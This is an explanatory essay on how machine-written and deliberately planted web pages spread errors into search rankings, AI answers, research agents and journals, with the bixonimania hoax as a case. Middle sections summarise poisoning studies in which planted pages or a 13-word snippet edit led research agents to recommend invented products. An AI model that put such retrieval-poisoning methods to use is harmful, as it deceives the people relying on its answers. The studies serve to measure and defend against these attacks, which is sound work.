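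Huang and colleagues also found a likely cause. They took three retrievers that had not learned from relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. All three shifted towards machine-written text. One of them, Contriever, went from a clear preference for human text on MS MARCO's own passages (0.28) to almost none (0.01). The marked passages tended to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest, and so does machine-written text. A retriever can therefore learn to score fluent text as more relevant. But fluency correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores (about 0.02 to 0.03), so they must have picked up other features as well.

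None of this shows how Google's or OpenAI's search ranks pages, because the companies don't publish their methods. But a small bias in ranking matters more as machine-written pages become more numerous. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this for 1,000 questions in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They started with ten real web pages per question and added up to twenty written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which combined the real pages in the style of a search-optimized site. They compared BM25 with a ranker that uses a language model.

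| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of the top ten, BM25 | Share of the top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

About 68 percent of the answers were correct at the start, and between 68 and 70 percent at the end. The machine-written pages contained the right answer more often than the originals (67 percent versus 52 percent) because each one combined several sources. But the search results became less independent of one another. Twenty pages rewritten from the same ten add no new evidence, yet someone who sees eight of them agree may think that eight people looked into the matter.

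Yu and colleagues then added pages with deliberately false names and numbers. These did much worse. BM25 gave them 14 to 24 percent of the top ten places, and the language-model ranker gave them less than 0.1 percent. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This is encouraging, but the false pages began as clickbait that made no use of the original pages, so the ranker may have rejected them for poor quality rather than for being false. Every question also had ten real pages to choose from. A careful research note with one wrong lemma would be of higher quality than clickbait, and it may have no competing pages.

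### What research agents do with a false page

An agent that runs many searches can compare sources, so it might seem safer than a single search. In *Poisoning the Well*, the software company Salesforce tested what happens when one of those sources is false. The test used two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, on 641 hard questions that take several searches to answer. For each question, the team prepared a page that confidently supported a particular wrong answer.

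When the team placed this page directly in the search results, the models gave the planted answer about 80 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from more than 20 percent to almost zero. It made little difference whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth. The models also searched less and reported more confidence. They began looking for support for the planted answer instead of looking for an answer, and often gave the planted one even when they found no support for it.

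In a more realistic version, the planted pages sat among more than 100,000 ordinary documents, and the model had to come across them by itself. The larger model then gave the planted answer to 22.9 percent of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 percent. Since accuracy fell by only about 13 percentage points, the planted answer probably replaced one that would have been wrong anyway in roughly ten of every hundred questions. When the planted pages supported only individual facts in the question, the rate of planted answers was 18.5 percent.

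Zhang and colleagues studied a smaller intervention, adding a sentence or so to an existing page. They gave three research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Dozens of searches can therefore depend on a few pages, any of which a member of the public might have written.

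The team's software added about 13 words to one page's search snippet as the agent received it, leaving the live web unchanged. The added words recommended something invented. Depending on the agent, 57 to 76 percent of runs retrieved the page, and 38 to 51 percent of those runs produced a report containing the invented name. Across all Co-STORM runs, including those that did not retrieve the page, the figure was 31 percent. One Co-STORM report listed Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, among real places to eat in Austin and called it "highly recommended".

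Longer pages did not weaken the effect much. When agents retrieved full Reddit threads, the invented name still appeared in 30 to 53 percent of reports, even though the added text made up less than 4 percent of the threads, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements that mostly lack official approval, altering one page led the agent to recommend an invented compound 10 percent of the time.

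The topic strongly affected how often agents repeated the false claim. When agents retrieved the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside assistance company in 67 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. If so, agents are most likely to repeat plausible claims about dull subjects, which are the kind most research notes contain.

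On two narrow topics, supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, the agents hardly ever retrieved the altered page. Changing an existing page works only if agents often visit it, and narrow topics have few such pages. This is consistent with Ray's experience that obscure questions are the easiest to get wrong, because a new page about something nobody else has covered doesn't depend on an older page being popular.

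Commercial agents may behave differently. Only 3 of the 748 citations in reports from OpenAI Deep Research pointed to user-written sites, compared with 623 of 5,157, or 12 percent, for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of an altered page on either agent without putting false text on the real web, which they considered unethical. They also didn't count GitHub or preprint servers as user-written sites, so the figures don't measure how often agents cite research notes.

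All three open-source agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Salesforce's models are also old. Newer ones probably resist better. Ray watched GPT-5.4 answer a question about a real Google update. This model, then the better of two in ChatGPT and available only to paying users, restricted some of its searches to the sites of two recognised experts, while the free model did not. This helps when recognised experts have written about the question, but for a theorem that an agent posted yesterday, there may be no such expert.

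### How accurate AI summaries are

To measure how often AI summaries are wrong in ordinary use, researchers need questions with known answers. The AI company Oumi ran such a test of Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. The team entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions, into Google (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One language model judged whether each Overview contained the right answer, and another judged whether the cited text supported each of the Overview's claims.

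Early in 2026, when Gemini 3 wrote Google's AI Overviews, 91 percent of the 1,609 Overviews that could be fully assessed contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were correct and had every claim supported by the cited text. That text supported 67 percent of all individual claims. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google had linked to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count.

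According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google found "serious holes" in the study. It objected that people don't normally ask such questions and that SimpleQA contains errors. The objection about typical questions is reasonable. Ray multiplies the 9 percent error rate by all Google searches to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, and people checked only a small sample of its judge's verdicts.

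Newer models do not necessarily improve both accuracy and support for claims. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, wrong answers fell from 11 percent with Gemini 2 to 6 percent with Gemini 3, but correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent of all answers. The Decoder and Ray report 37 and 56 percent as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be about 42 and 60 percent. The Times may have calculated its figures from a different sample. If it did not, someone changed the denominator between the study and the news coverage, and no one who repeated the figures noticed the change.

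Checking an answer against its sources would not detect the kind of error that Ray planted. Her article described a January update and leftover pizza, so a summary repeating both would count as fully supported. Google could score 100 percent on tests of whether its answers match their sources, even if it repeated the claims of every false page. Tests of correctness catch such errors, but only for questions whose answers somebody already knows, so they can't check an unverified research result.

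### From a joke preprint to a medical journal

The invented claim that spread furthest in these studies went from blog posts and preprints into chatbot answers and then a journal. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up bixonimania, a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They wrote two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server.

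The researcher who made up the disease made the hoax easy to spot. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes an author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", an acknowledgment thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and a statement in the methods section that the whole paper was made up. She thought the blog posts might have some effect but did not expect much from the preprints, and she was surprised when chatbots used both.

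Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Some of the questions used the disease's name, so the hoax pages matched them almost perfectly. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested pinkeye and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

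She designed the experiment to show students how text gets into training data through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many AI companies use. But the answers from April 2024 came only weeks after the first blog post, which is very little time for a new model to learn from it. Those chatbots more likely found the pages through live search. The difference matters because a live search can show its sources, while a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without citing any page.

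Bixonimania entered the medical literature in November 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India and found that more severe cases were associated with more screen time. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM [dark circles] linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the hoax papers. The invented disease was more believable because it fitted a finding from real patients.

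The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the three doctors disagree with the decision. It does not explain how the reference to the fictitious disease got into the article. The doctors may have cited a paper they had not read, or software may have suggested the sentence. Reviewers and editors also missed the error.

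Osmanovic Thunström says the article made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. She reports this as an observation, without before-and-after measurements. Her claim is plausible because a retriever or reader that ranks journals above blogs would treat the article as a separate and better source, even though everything in it about bixonimania came from the hoax.

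The effect of many rounds of this is less clear. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which language models retrieve articles they wrote themselves, and their answers "collapse", to use the paper's term. Tests in which one model retrieves another's articles are still to come. They would be closer to the real web, where many models and people write.

### Why an honest mistake may travel differently

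The rates from tests that plant falsehoods are probably too high for a typical wrong note by an agent. Someone who plants a falsehood chooses a subject with little competition and writes a page to match the question. Salesforce, for example, wrote a separate page for each of its 641 questions. An agent that makes a mistake in a proof hasn't chosen its subject for lack of competition or written its note to match a question. The note may have a technical title that few searches match, and the mistake may be on page 30. Most errors in the Purdue drafts, if there are any, would be in answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

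In other ways, an honest mistake is harder to stop. A sign error comes with no giveaway like the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements of the bixonimania hoax. The work around it may be correct and careful, with code that runs. The author sincerely believes the result and will defend it. Nobody tracks the error's spread because nobody knows it is false, which also explains why researchers have followed hoaxes and not mistakes.

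Models tend to make the same mistakes, so two agents can reach the same wrong result separately, and their notes will then look like independent confirmation. Hoaxers have to spread copies of their claim to get the same effect. Salesforce collected its wrong answers from GPT-5 and three other models that had failed on the same questions, so an agent could have published any of them without any intent to deceive.

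An error can also arise when an accurate claim is repeated. The count of accepted proofs on Left to Solve was accurate on the website, but within a few days news outlets in several countries were reporting it as a count of solved open problems, though nobody had planted a false claim. The Purdue agents' sentence about certified bounds for 203 test problems could similarly become "AI solves 203 optimisation problems", which is wrong but shorter and sounds better.

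## Measuring the effect on online knowledge as a whole

Hoaxes like bixonimania show that one false page can reach AI answers and even a medical journal, but not how often this happens. To find out whether unchecked notes are making online knowledge less reliable, researchers first have to decide which rate to measure.

### The chance that an unchecked note spoils an answer

An unchecked note makes an AI answer wrong only if the answer tool retrieves the note, the note is wrong on the point in question, and the answer repeats the error. The share of answers that such notes make wrong is therefore

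chance of retrieval × chance that the note is wrong × chance that the answer repeats the error.

Suppose a tool retrieves an unchecked note for 5 percent of questions, 30 percent of those notes are wrong, and half of the answers that draw on a wrong note repeat the error. Then 0.75 percent of the tool's answers (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50) repeat an error from an unchecked note.

These values are assumptions, though the last has some support. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half the cases. "Wrong" here has to mean wrong about the question asked, because an error on page 30 does not harm someone who asks about page 2.

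Halving any of the three factors halves the result, but some factors can change more than others. The table uses invented values for a common question, which many pages address, and a rare one, which hardly any do.

| Question | Tool retrieves a note | Note is wrong | Answer repeats the error | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% | 30% | 20% | 0.06% |
| Rare | 80% | 30% | 80% | 19% |

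For common questions, the number of errors depends mostly on how often the tool retrieves the notes. If it became ten times as likely to retrieve them, errors would rise tenfold. For rare questions, the tool will almost always retrieve the note, so improving the note's accuracy helps more. If checking reduced the share of wrong notes from 30 to 3 percent, the share of affected answers would fall from 19 to 2 percent. Even if only one question in fifty is rare, rare questions account for 87 percent of the affected answers in this example. An average over all questions would hide this concentration, and researchers ask many rare questions.

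The formula overstates the harm when the tool would have been wrong anyway, as often happened in Salesforce's test with planted pages. A proper measurement would run each question twice, with and without the note. Estimating a rate of 0.75 percent to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 4,600 randomly chosen questions, but experts would have to examine only the 230 or so for which the tool retrieved a note. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. Each available study covers one part of the problem, such as how many papers people post or how many references are invented.

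### More preprints, and who writes them

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for statistical traces of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. It counted authors as adopting AI from the month of their first abstract with these traces, then compared their output with that of similar authors whose abstracts had none. Adopters posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN, a social science archive.

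Part of this increase comes from the way they dated adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* papers in a month is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 15 percent, an author who posts one paper has a 15 percent chance of being counted as an adopter that month, and an author who posts four has a 48 percent chance. The month before adoption, used as the baseline, contains no flagged papers by definition, so authors tend to have posted fewer papers that month. Output then appears to rise even if nothing has changed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find" and got almost the same increase.

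Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the flaw is real, but show that it doesn't explain the whole association. When they compared the detector with a random flag that fires equally often, adopters were still 13 to 20 percent more productive. With a stricter choice of comparison authors, the difference was about 7 percent. These figures are safer to quote than the original 36 percent, but people who take up AI might have been about to publish more anyway. The data also end before agents could carry out research.

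Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had Claude Opus 5.5 fit a growth trend to arXiv's monthly submission counts and look for breaks in it, without using an AI detector. The number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to November 2025, similar to the archive's earlier growth, so chatbots had no visible effect on it. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number was 17 percent above that trend. The excess was largest in mathematics, where monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

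About two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more authors, and less than a fifth from authors who each wrote more. Papers with a single author rose by 70 percent in a year in mathematics and 71 percent in condensed-matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44 percent even though the field's total output fell. Experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements, did not shift towards single authors. Contaldi infers that AI tools can now take a research problem to completion, and that the effect is largest in fields where people do all the work at a desk.

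The timing and the differences between fields fit this explanation, but they don't show that any particular paper was written by AI. Any other change that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 would produce the same pattern. Disclosed AI use accounts for only part of the rise. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite figures showing that disclosed substantive use of AI in mathematics preprints rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in the first three weeks of August. Contaldi found 79 percent more mathematics papers that August than a year earlier, which means ordinary growth would not explain about 40 percent of the month's papers. Either most people who used AI did not disclose it, or something else also increased the number of papers.

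An increase in the number of papers doesn't necessarily lower their average quality. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no traces of AI, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. These results concern the relationship between complex prose and quality, and don't establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

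### Counting references to papers that do not exist

Wrong claims are hard to count across millions of papers, but a computer can check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, a small and stable share of references matched nothing in the databases, mostly because of typing errors and obscure sources. The team counted only the increase above that level as invented references. They estimated that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They projected a total of 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025.

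An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues covered a similar number of biomedical papers and found far fewer invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references among the 97.1 million it could check, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one reference in 370 for PubMed Central.

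The two studies cover different periods, but their methods probably explain most of the gap. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number and then confirmed the suspicious ones, so it missed invented references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues included those but could only estimate a total. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, and that rise is better established than either study's overall figure. Neither study proves that a model invented any particular reference, since paper mills invent them too.

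Automatic checkers are not yet accurate enough to give a reliable count of problematic references. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 problematic ones.

Most of the invented references are scattered among real ones in ordinary-looking papers, so removing a few terrible papers would leave most of them in place. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published journal versions. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that publishers had not responded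 in 98.4 percent of the cases in the *Lancet* audit.

Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only as references in other papers. These entries distort Zhao and colleagues' count of invented references, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title. An invented title passes this test if enough people copy it, so the method will miss more invented references as copying increases.

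A false reference shows that nobody looked the source up, though it doesn't make the paper's result wrong. Such references are most common in papers by one author or a small team. In mathematics and condensed-matter physics, single-author papers have also increased the fastest since late 2025.

### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a public dataset on Americans' health that software can download and analyse in minutes. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition. Such papers averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening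 quality of science’* (2025) misreported the yearly average of four as the total for all eight years, which made the rise look even steeper.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported a statistically significant link with depression. A researcher who tests 28 factors in one study has to apply a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance, but researchers who test one factor per paper do not. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this across all 28 results, only 13 remained significant. The other 15 links may still be real. However, the correction counted only published tests, and nobody knows how many others people ran and discarded.

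Repetition can also make a weak result look well supported. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 papers using NHANES survey data that studied the same factor and the same condition as another paper. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Three of the 411 link low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappears after accounting for diet and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful one had 2. An AI tool that picked one of these four papers at random would have a 75 percent chance of picking one that Maupin and colleagues consider unsound, or 94 percent if it picked in proportion to citations.

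The rise coincides with the spread of AI, but the papers don't show how people produced them. Maupin and colleagues showed only that the method is feasible, by having language models rewrite three existing papers with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and none exceeded the warning level of a leading plagiarism checker. They also searched mainly for topics they already associated with paper mills, so these figures don't apply to medical research in general.

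### How much of the web machines have written

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half, depending on which pages people count.

| Pages counted | Share that a detector classed as machine-written |
|---|---|
| Random English-language pages, July 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 10% |
| Those published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 (Pew Research Center) | 35% |
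| New English-language articles since early 2025 (Graphite) | about half |
| Pages that four AI tools cited (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | about 16% |

ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports Pew's two figures. According to The Next Web (2026), they differ because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. Commercial sites supply most of the machine-written pages. The machine-written share is about 10 percent for .com addresses and 1 percent for .edu and .gov. The marketing company Graphite counted only articles and lists with a publication date, which leaves out shop pages, forums and much else. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the machine-written share of the pages Graphite counted reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48 percent within two, then stopped growing. In 2022 the European police agency Europol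 estimated that machines would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

Machine-written pages make up a different share of what people read than of what is published. According to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, Graphite also found that most machine-written articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. The exposure formula gives no weight to a page that no tool retrieves. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) therefore uses the links between sites to give more weight to pages that people are more likely to see. Even a perfect estimate of what people see would not measure whether the pages are right.

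### How reliable research was before

These counts mean little unless they are compared with the errors already in the published literature. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that large replication projects reproduced 36 percent of the tested results in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second study may have been too small or used different conditions. Still, these rates are much lower than most readers would expect of peer-reviewed work, and journals rarely retract papers. Even in 2022, there were only about 20 retractions for every 10,000 papers published.

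These figures come from peer-reviewed experiments on people, so they aren't directly comparable to the success rates of agents. For example, Bolzano's developers thought 62 percent of its promising answers were real solutions, but that figure describes mathematical arguments before any expert had read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few similar measurements for published proofs, so there is hardly any baseline for mathematics, where agents are posting most.

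The result of the exposure formula changes when it includes a baseline. If an answer tool would otherwise have used a human-written page that is wrong 20 percent of the time, using an unchecked note that is wrong 30 percent of the time raises the source's error rate by only 10 percentage points. With the earlier values, the increase is 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.50, or 0.25 percent of answers, a third of the original figure. If the notes were more reliable than the pages they replaced, answers would improve.

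### Training new models on machine-written text

People have also worried that models will get worse as they train on text written by other models. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature*, in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. After several rounds, the models produced repetitive nonsense.

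Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. The next model then cannot learn it. This loss depends on each generation training almost entirely on the previous generation's output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

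Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens if people add machine-written text to the old data and throw nothing away. The models did not collapse. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of measurements, and the next batch comes from that estimate. If every batch replaces the last, each round adds the same expected squared error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large as after the first. If all batches stay in the pool, the new batch in round *n* is only one part in *n* of the data and adds only 1/*n*² as much. The total is then

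1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first error.

New pages on the web mostly add to old ones rather than replace them, and developers can filter what they train on, so general model collapse seems unlikely. But old data can't correct a false claim that appears only in a new research note. If the only page about a lemma is wrong, a model that learns about the lemma from the web will learn the wrong version, however much human text it also trains on. Zhao and colleagues warn that models could learn invented references this way, because companies often train them on the open archives where those references appear. Nobody seems to have measured how many false claims models have learned from research notes.

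### What the extra papers cost in attention

Even correct papers take time to read. Ma points out that a research community can keep its literature reliable only while its members can manage the total work of checking, which is the number of papers multiplied by the effort needed to check each one. If mathematicians receive twice as many papers and spend the same total time on them, each paper gets half as much. Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of it on this checking.

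Reviewers have started to delegate work to AI too. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports that the AI-detection company Pangram classed 21 percent of the reviews at one ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. Matt Spick, one of Suchak's co-authors, told Times Higher Education that formulaic papers could leave reviewers less able to assess meaningful research. Neither the NHANES studies nor the preprint counts measure how many good papers reviewers have neglected as a result.

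The evidence is mixed on whether researchers who use AI cite more prominent work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI cited more books, newer papers and slightly less famous work. Zhao and colleagues looked only at papers with invented references, and found that the real references in them also favoured prominent researchers. Both findings can be true, because authors who let a model write their reference list may differ from those who use it to search. A study of 41 million papers, also cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, associates the use of AI with higher output but a narrower range of topics.

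Tao has warned that an undigested solution, one that is correct but that nobody has turned into an explanation, can discourage people from looking for a more instructive proof. Journals and colleagues usually give most credit to whoever proves a theorem first, so a second proof is a poor use of a young mathematician's time, even if it would teach the field more.

This doesn't always happen. In August 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven, lie where the hypothesis predicts. The previous best was about 42 percent. Human mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and an independent proof of the same bounds by a different method followed by the end of September. But the Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A modest bound in a folder of 1,699 pages is much less likely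 to attract a second proof, and Tao's warning seems most serious for such results.

### Correct results and repaired papers

The same wave of output has also produced new knowledge. The zeta result came about after an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked the model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof has been checked in Lean. Many of OpenAI's October results have also passed Lean. Totals for the more ordinary gains are harder to trust. One system that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results, but experts reviewed only 15, and one result later turned out to be already known.

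Agents can also make the existing literature more reliable by rereading old papers that no human will review again. In both the audit of computational physics papers and the Purdue runs, agents found apparent faults in work that was already public.

Such repairs could matter more than the new errors, because people and answer tools rely heavily on established papers. Suppose answer tools use established pages for 80 percent of questions, 20 percent of those pages are wrong on the point asked about, and half of the answers based on the wrong pages repeat the error. If agents' audits lowered the 20 percent to 18, wrong answers would fall by 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.8 percentage points. That would slightly more than cancel the 0.75 percent in the first example. These values are again invented, and the gain would appear only if the agents' objections were right and somebody corrected the pages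 that the tools retrieve.

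## Tracing a published error and correcting it

Before anyone can correct an error that many pages repeat, somebody has to find out where it came from. A reader who doubts an AI summary can often do this without understanding the research:

1. Open every page that the summary cites and find the sentence that makes the claim. Ignore pages that don't contain it.
2. Look for each page's own source, then for that source's source, until the trail ends.
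3. Count the places where the trails end, not the pages.
4. At each origin, look for a record of checks and see which version of the claim they cover.
5. Search for a withdrawal, a correction or a newer version.

### Five pages and one note

Suppose the Purdue agents' first count, certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, had gone online in a note before the audit reduced it. A month later, an AI summary repeats the figure and cites five pages (all fictional).

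| Page | Source it gives | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| News article | Link to the note | The note |
| Newsletter | Link to the news article | The note |
| Company blog | None, but the same figure and the same odd phrase as the newsletter | Almost certainly the note |
| Question-and-answer site | Link to the company blog | Almost certainly the note |
| Preprint on a related method | Citation of the note | The note |

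The company blog gives no source, so the reader has to look for details it shares with other pages. Two people counting separately could both arrive at 269, but they would be unlikely to describe it in the same odd phrase. Lily Ray's planted story about a Google update was easy to trace because nobody else would have invented its detail about leftover pizza. Searching for the figure and the phrase together, then comparing dates, can show which page came first.

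The preprint looks like the best of the five, but its authors may have cited the note without checking it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that other researchers' first two papers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction took it as stated and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof. So the reader has to see what the preprint's authors did with the note. The preprint is a second origin if they replayed the certificates themselves, but not if they only mentioned the figure in their introduction.

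All five pages here have one origin, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent reports would be. Suppose a page is four times as likely to report a claim of this kind if it is true as if it is false, and the reader initially gives the claim a 50 percent chance of being true. One report raises that chance to 80 percent, and copies of that report don't raise it further. Five independent reports would raise it to 99.9 percent, because the odds would become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

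The second proof of Anthropic's result on the zeta function is a good example of an independent source, because it uses a different method. Two notes from agents running the same model are weaker evidence, since both agents may have made the same mistake.

A reader who opens the note itself finds the label "reviewed by agents" and a newer version that gives 203. All five pages are out of date, which can happen without any of their writers being dishonest.

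The place to look for a withdrawal notice depends on where the work is hosted. On arXiv, it is the abstract page, not the PDF. The page for *Spectral Fingerprints of Algebraic Cycles* (Hajebi and Hajebi, 2025), a paper about the Hodge conjecture, still shows the title and authors, below a notice that arXiv's administrators have withdrawn it. Authors can also withdraw their own papers. Ten days after posting *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, Terasoma (2002) replaced the abstract with an apology that begins "Please forget our result!!" and admits a fatal mistake. Someone who saved either PDF on the first day would not see the notice in their copy.

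Readers can check a journal article against the Retraction Watch database, which anyone can download through Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for publishers. The database held more than 37,000 retractions in December 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022). It is unlikely to include a note on GitHub, so readers need to check the repository's own list of changes for corrections. Finding no notice anywhere is weak evidence that a result is right, because a notice can come many years later. The same issue of *Weekend reads* links to the story of a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after first submitting it.

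### What the builder of an answer tool can do

Few people will trace every answer this way, so the reliability of the answers they get depends largely on the companies that build answer tools. These companies can favour well-checked sources, treat copies as one source, look up retractions, show how uncertain an answer is, or decline to answer.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a simple method that reorders retrieved pages using a reliability weight for each type of source. In a collection of 120 documents, the method moved some of the deliberately misleading ones down the ranking, but it did worse than ordinary ranking on two of the ten test questions. The paper says that even this partial success was to be expected, because the misleading documents were labelled as low-reliability types. The weights were also set by hand and not checked against any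 independent measure of credibility. On the web, someone who publishes a false page can make it look like any type of source.

A source's type is also a poor substitute for a record of how its claims were checked. *Cureus* is a medical journal, so a tool that gives journals more weight would have favoured its article presenting bixonimania as a real condition. It would be better to base the weight on how the particular claim was checked, but the tool can do that only if the publisher has recorded the checks in machine-readable form.

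Weighting pages by reliability helps little when only one of them answers the question. Suppose a program ranks pages by multiplying relevance by reliability. An unchecked note with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.45. A reviewed survey that barely touches the question, with a relevance of 0.3 and a reliability of 1, scores 0.3, so the note still ranks first. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes also using reliability later, to guide the chain of reasoning by which the model reaches its answer.

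A blunter measure is to block whole sites. When Zhang and colleagues planted invented products in research agents' search results, blocking sites with user-written content stopped the planted claims. But it also removed first-hand accounts of products and local recommendations, according to Search Engine Land. For some products, those sites may be the only ones with accounts from people who have used them.

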